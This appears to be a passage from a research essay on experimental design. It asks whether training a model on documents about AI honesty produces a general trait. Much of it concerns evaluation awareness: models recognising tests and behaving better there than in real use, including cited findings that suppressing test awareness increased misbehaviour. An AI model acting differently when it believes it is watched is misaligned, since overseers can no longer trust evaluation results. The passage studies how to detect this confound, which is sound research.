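In a study of dispositions, a strong trace suggests that the training was too narrow. The subject of the documents now affects how the model processes unrelated text, which is a general shift in one sense, but a model that is always primed for the topic of AI errors may still not admit its own. The topic arm helps identify the source of the trace. If the trace is equally strong in the topic and trait arms, it comes from the subject of the documents rather than from how the AIs in them behave.

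A faint trace is not evidence of a general shift either. The design above mixes documents and replayed text in equal parts, and at that ratio the agents of Minder and colleagues mostly failed to identify the details of the training. But the documents would still share a pattern of choice that the model could have learned to complete, so only behaviour in held-out frames is direct evidence about *g*.

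### Evaluation awareness

A model may also behave better in tests because it recognises them as tests. This is a problem for the design because the resulting scores can look like *g*. A habit tied to two-option dilemmas disappears in a chat or a tool task, but a model that recognises artificial situations could score well in every frame that looks like a test and still behave worse in ordinary use. Documents about AI oversight could plausibly strengthen this recognition, as OpenAI acknowledged for its own experiment.

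Strong models can often tell tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) had models sort transcripts into these two categories. According to Devbunova, the best models scored about 0.83 and people about 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Recognising a test can also change how a model behaves. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) summarises work at OpenAI, Apollo Research and Anthropic in which suppressing a model's awareness of being tested increased its misbehaviour.

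The ability is much weaker in models that a small team can train. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 open models on transcripts from the same collection. Models with up to 2 billion parameters scored close to chance, and the best model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714. Instruction tuning added 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family, while a tenfold increase in size added about 0.07. So a base model may pass this check and then fail it after post-training.

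What small models recognise is often just the format. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, had six models explain why a prompt was or was not a test. In models below 5 billion parameters, formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons. In models of around 12 billion, they made up about 60%, and reasoning about the purpose of the prompt or memory of known benchmarks accounted for about 35%. (The reasons that a model states may not be the ones that moved it.)

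Devbunova found the same weakness in the detectors that researchers use. She trained a simple classifier on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to separate benchmark questions from casual user requests. The classifier labelled 94.5% of real user requests as tests when they were rewritten in benchmark format. When she trained it on examples that crossed format with purpose, that error rate fell to 7.2%. Her study used a single model, but Nayan and colleagues saw a similar drop in performance when they put the same crossed prompts to models directly. The score for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 0.644 to 0.491.

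This makes awareness and frame overlap less distinct than their names suggest. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between a model that has overfitted to features of a test and one that uses those features to pursue different aims in different contexts. The two models behave identically within the test. Either would count against the claim that a model has become honest, though the second is far more worrying.

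The team can run some inexpensive checks:

- **Ask afterwards.** The researchers behind *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), work on the methods of the UK's AI Security Institute, show a model its own transcript and ask whether it came from a test. If the trait arm answers yes more often than the topic arm, awareness is a live explanation. Some suspicion is unavoidable, because models rarely meet such high stakes in real use.
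- **Change the cue and keep the frame.** The same chat prompt can say that a grader will assess the reply, that the situation is real, or neither. The team needs all three versions. Across 35 models, Nayan and colleagues found that both added sentences lowered compliance with harmful requests, by 4.8 points for the grader and 5.8 for the real situation. Comparing only the grader version with the plain one would have looked like evidence of awareness.
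- **Look at the opposite arm.** Its documents discuss tests and oversight as much as the trait documents do. If awareness explains a gain, the opposite arm should gain as well.
- **Test the detector.** These checks need a positive control of their own, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* gives a recipe for building one from synthetic documents that GPT-4.1 wrote.

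### When distant tests are noisy or too hard

The obvious objection to this design is that it is biased against finding that the document training worked. A two-option question gives a clear score for every prompt, but a tool task produces long, rambling replies from a model that may barely be able to use the tool, so noise can hide a real improvement. A sceptic could then count every failed measurement as proof that the model had only imitated a frame.

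The complaint about noise is correct. Suppose the team has 500 chat scenarios and only a fifth of the replies are usable. The standard error of the difference between two arms is then about 7 points, so the study would often miss a 10-point shift. If every reply were usable, the standard error would be about 3 points. Sampling several replies per scenario helps somewhat, as does giving every arm the same scenarios and comparing the arms on each one.

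But a noisy estimate near zero doesn't have to count as evidence of no shift. If the strong positive control fails in a frame, the team should report that the frame can't be measured for this model and leave it out of the estimate of *g*. If the control succeeds, the interpretation depends on the width of the interval. An interval of −8 to 10 for the far shift is inconsistent with a general shift of 30. An interval of −20 to 35 includes both zero and 30, so it doesn't support the sceptic's view.

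A test can also differ from the documents without being difficult. If a story breaks off when the AI notices the mistake in the March figures, even a small base model can complete it in one sentence. In the chat frame, the user can mention in the prompt that the March figures look high. The model then doesn't need to do the arithmetic, which makes the prompt somewhat easier than real use, but the prompt still tests whether the model will honestly admit the mistake.

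For the hardest frames, the team can train a larger model for only the trait and topic arms and run the other comparisons on the smaller one. If even that is too expensive, the team can still report that its documents changed how the model answers two-option dilemmas about errors, and leave the question of honesty open.
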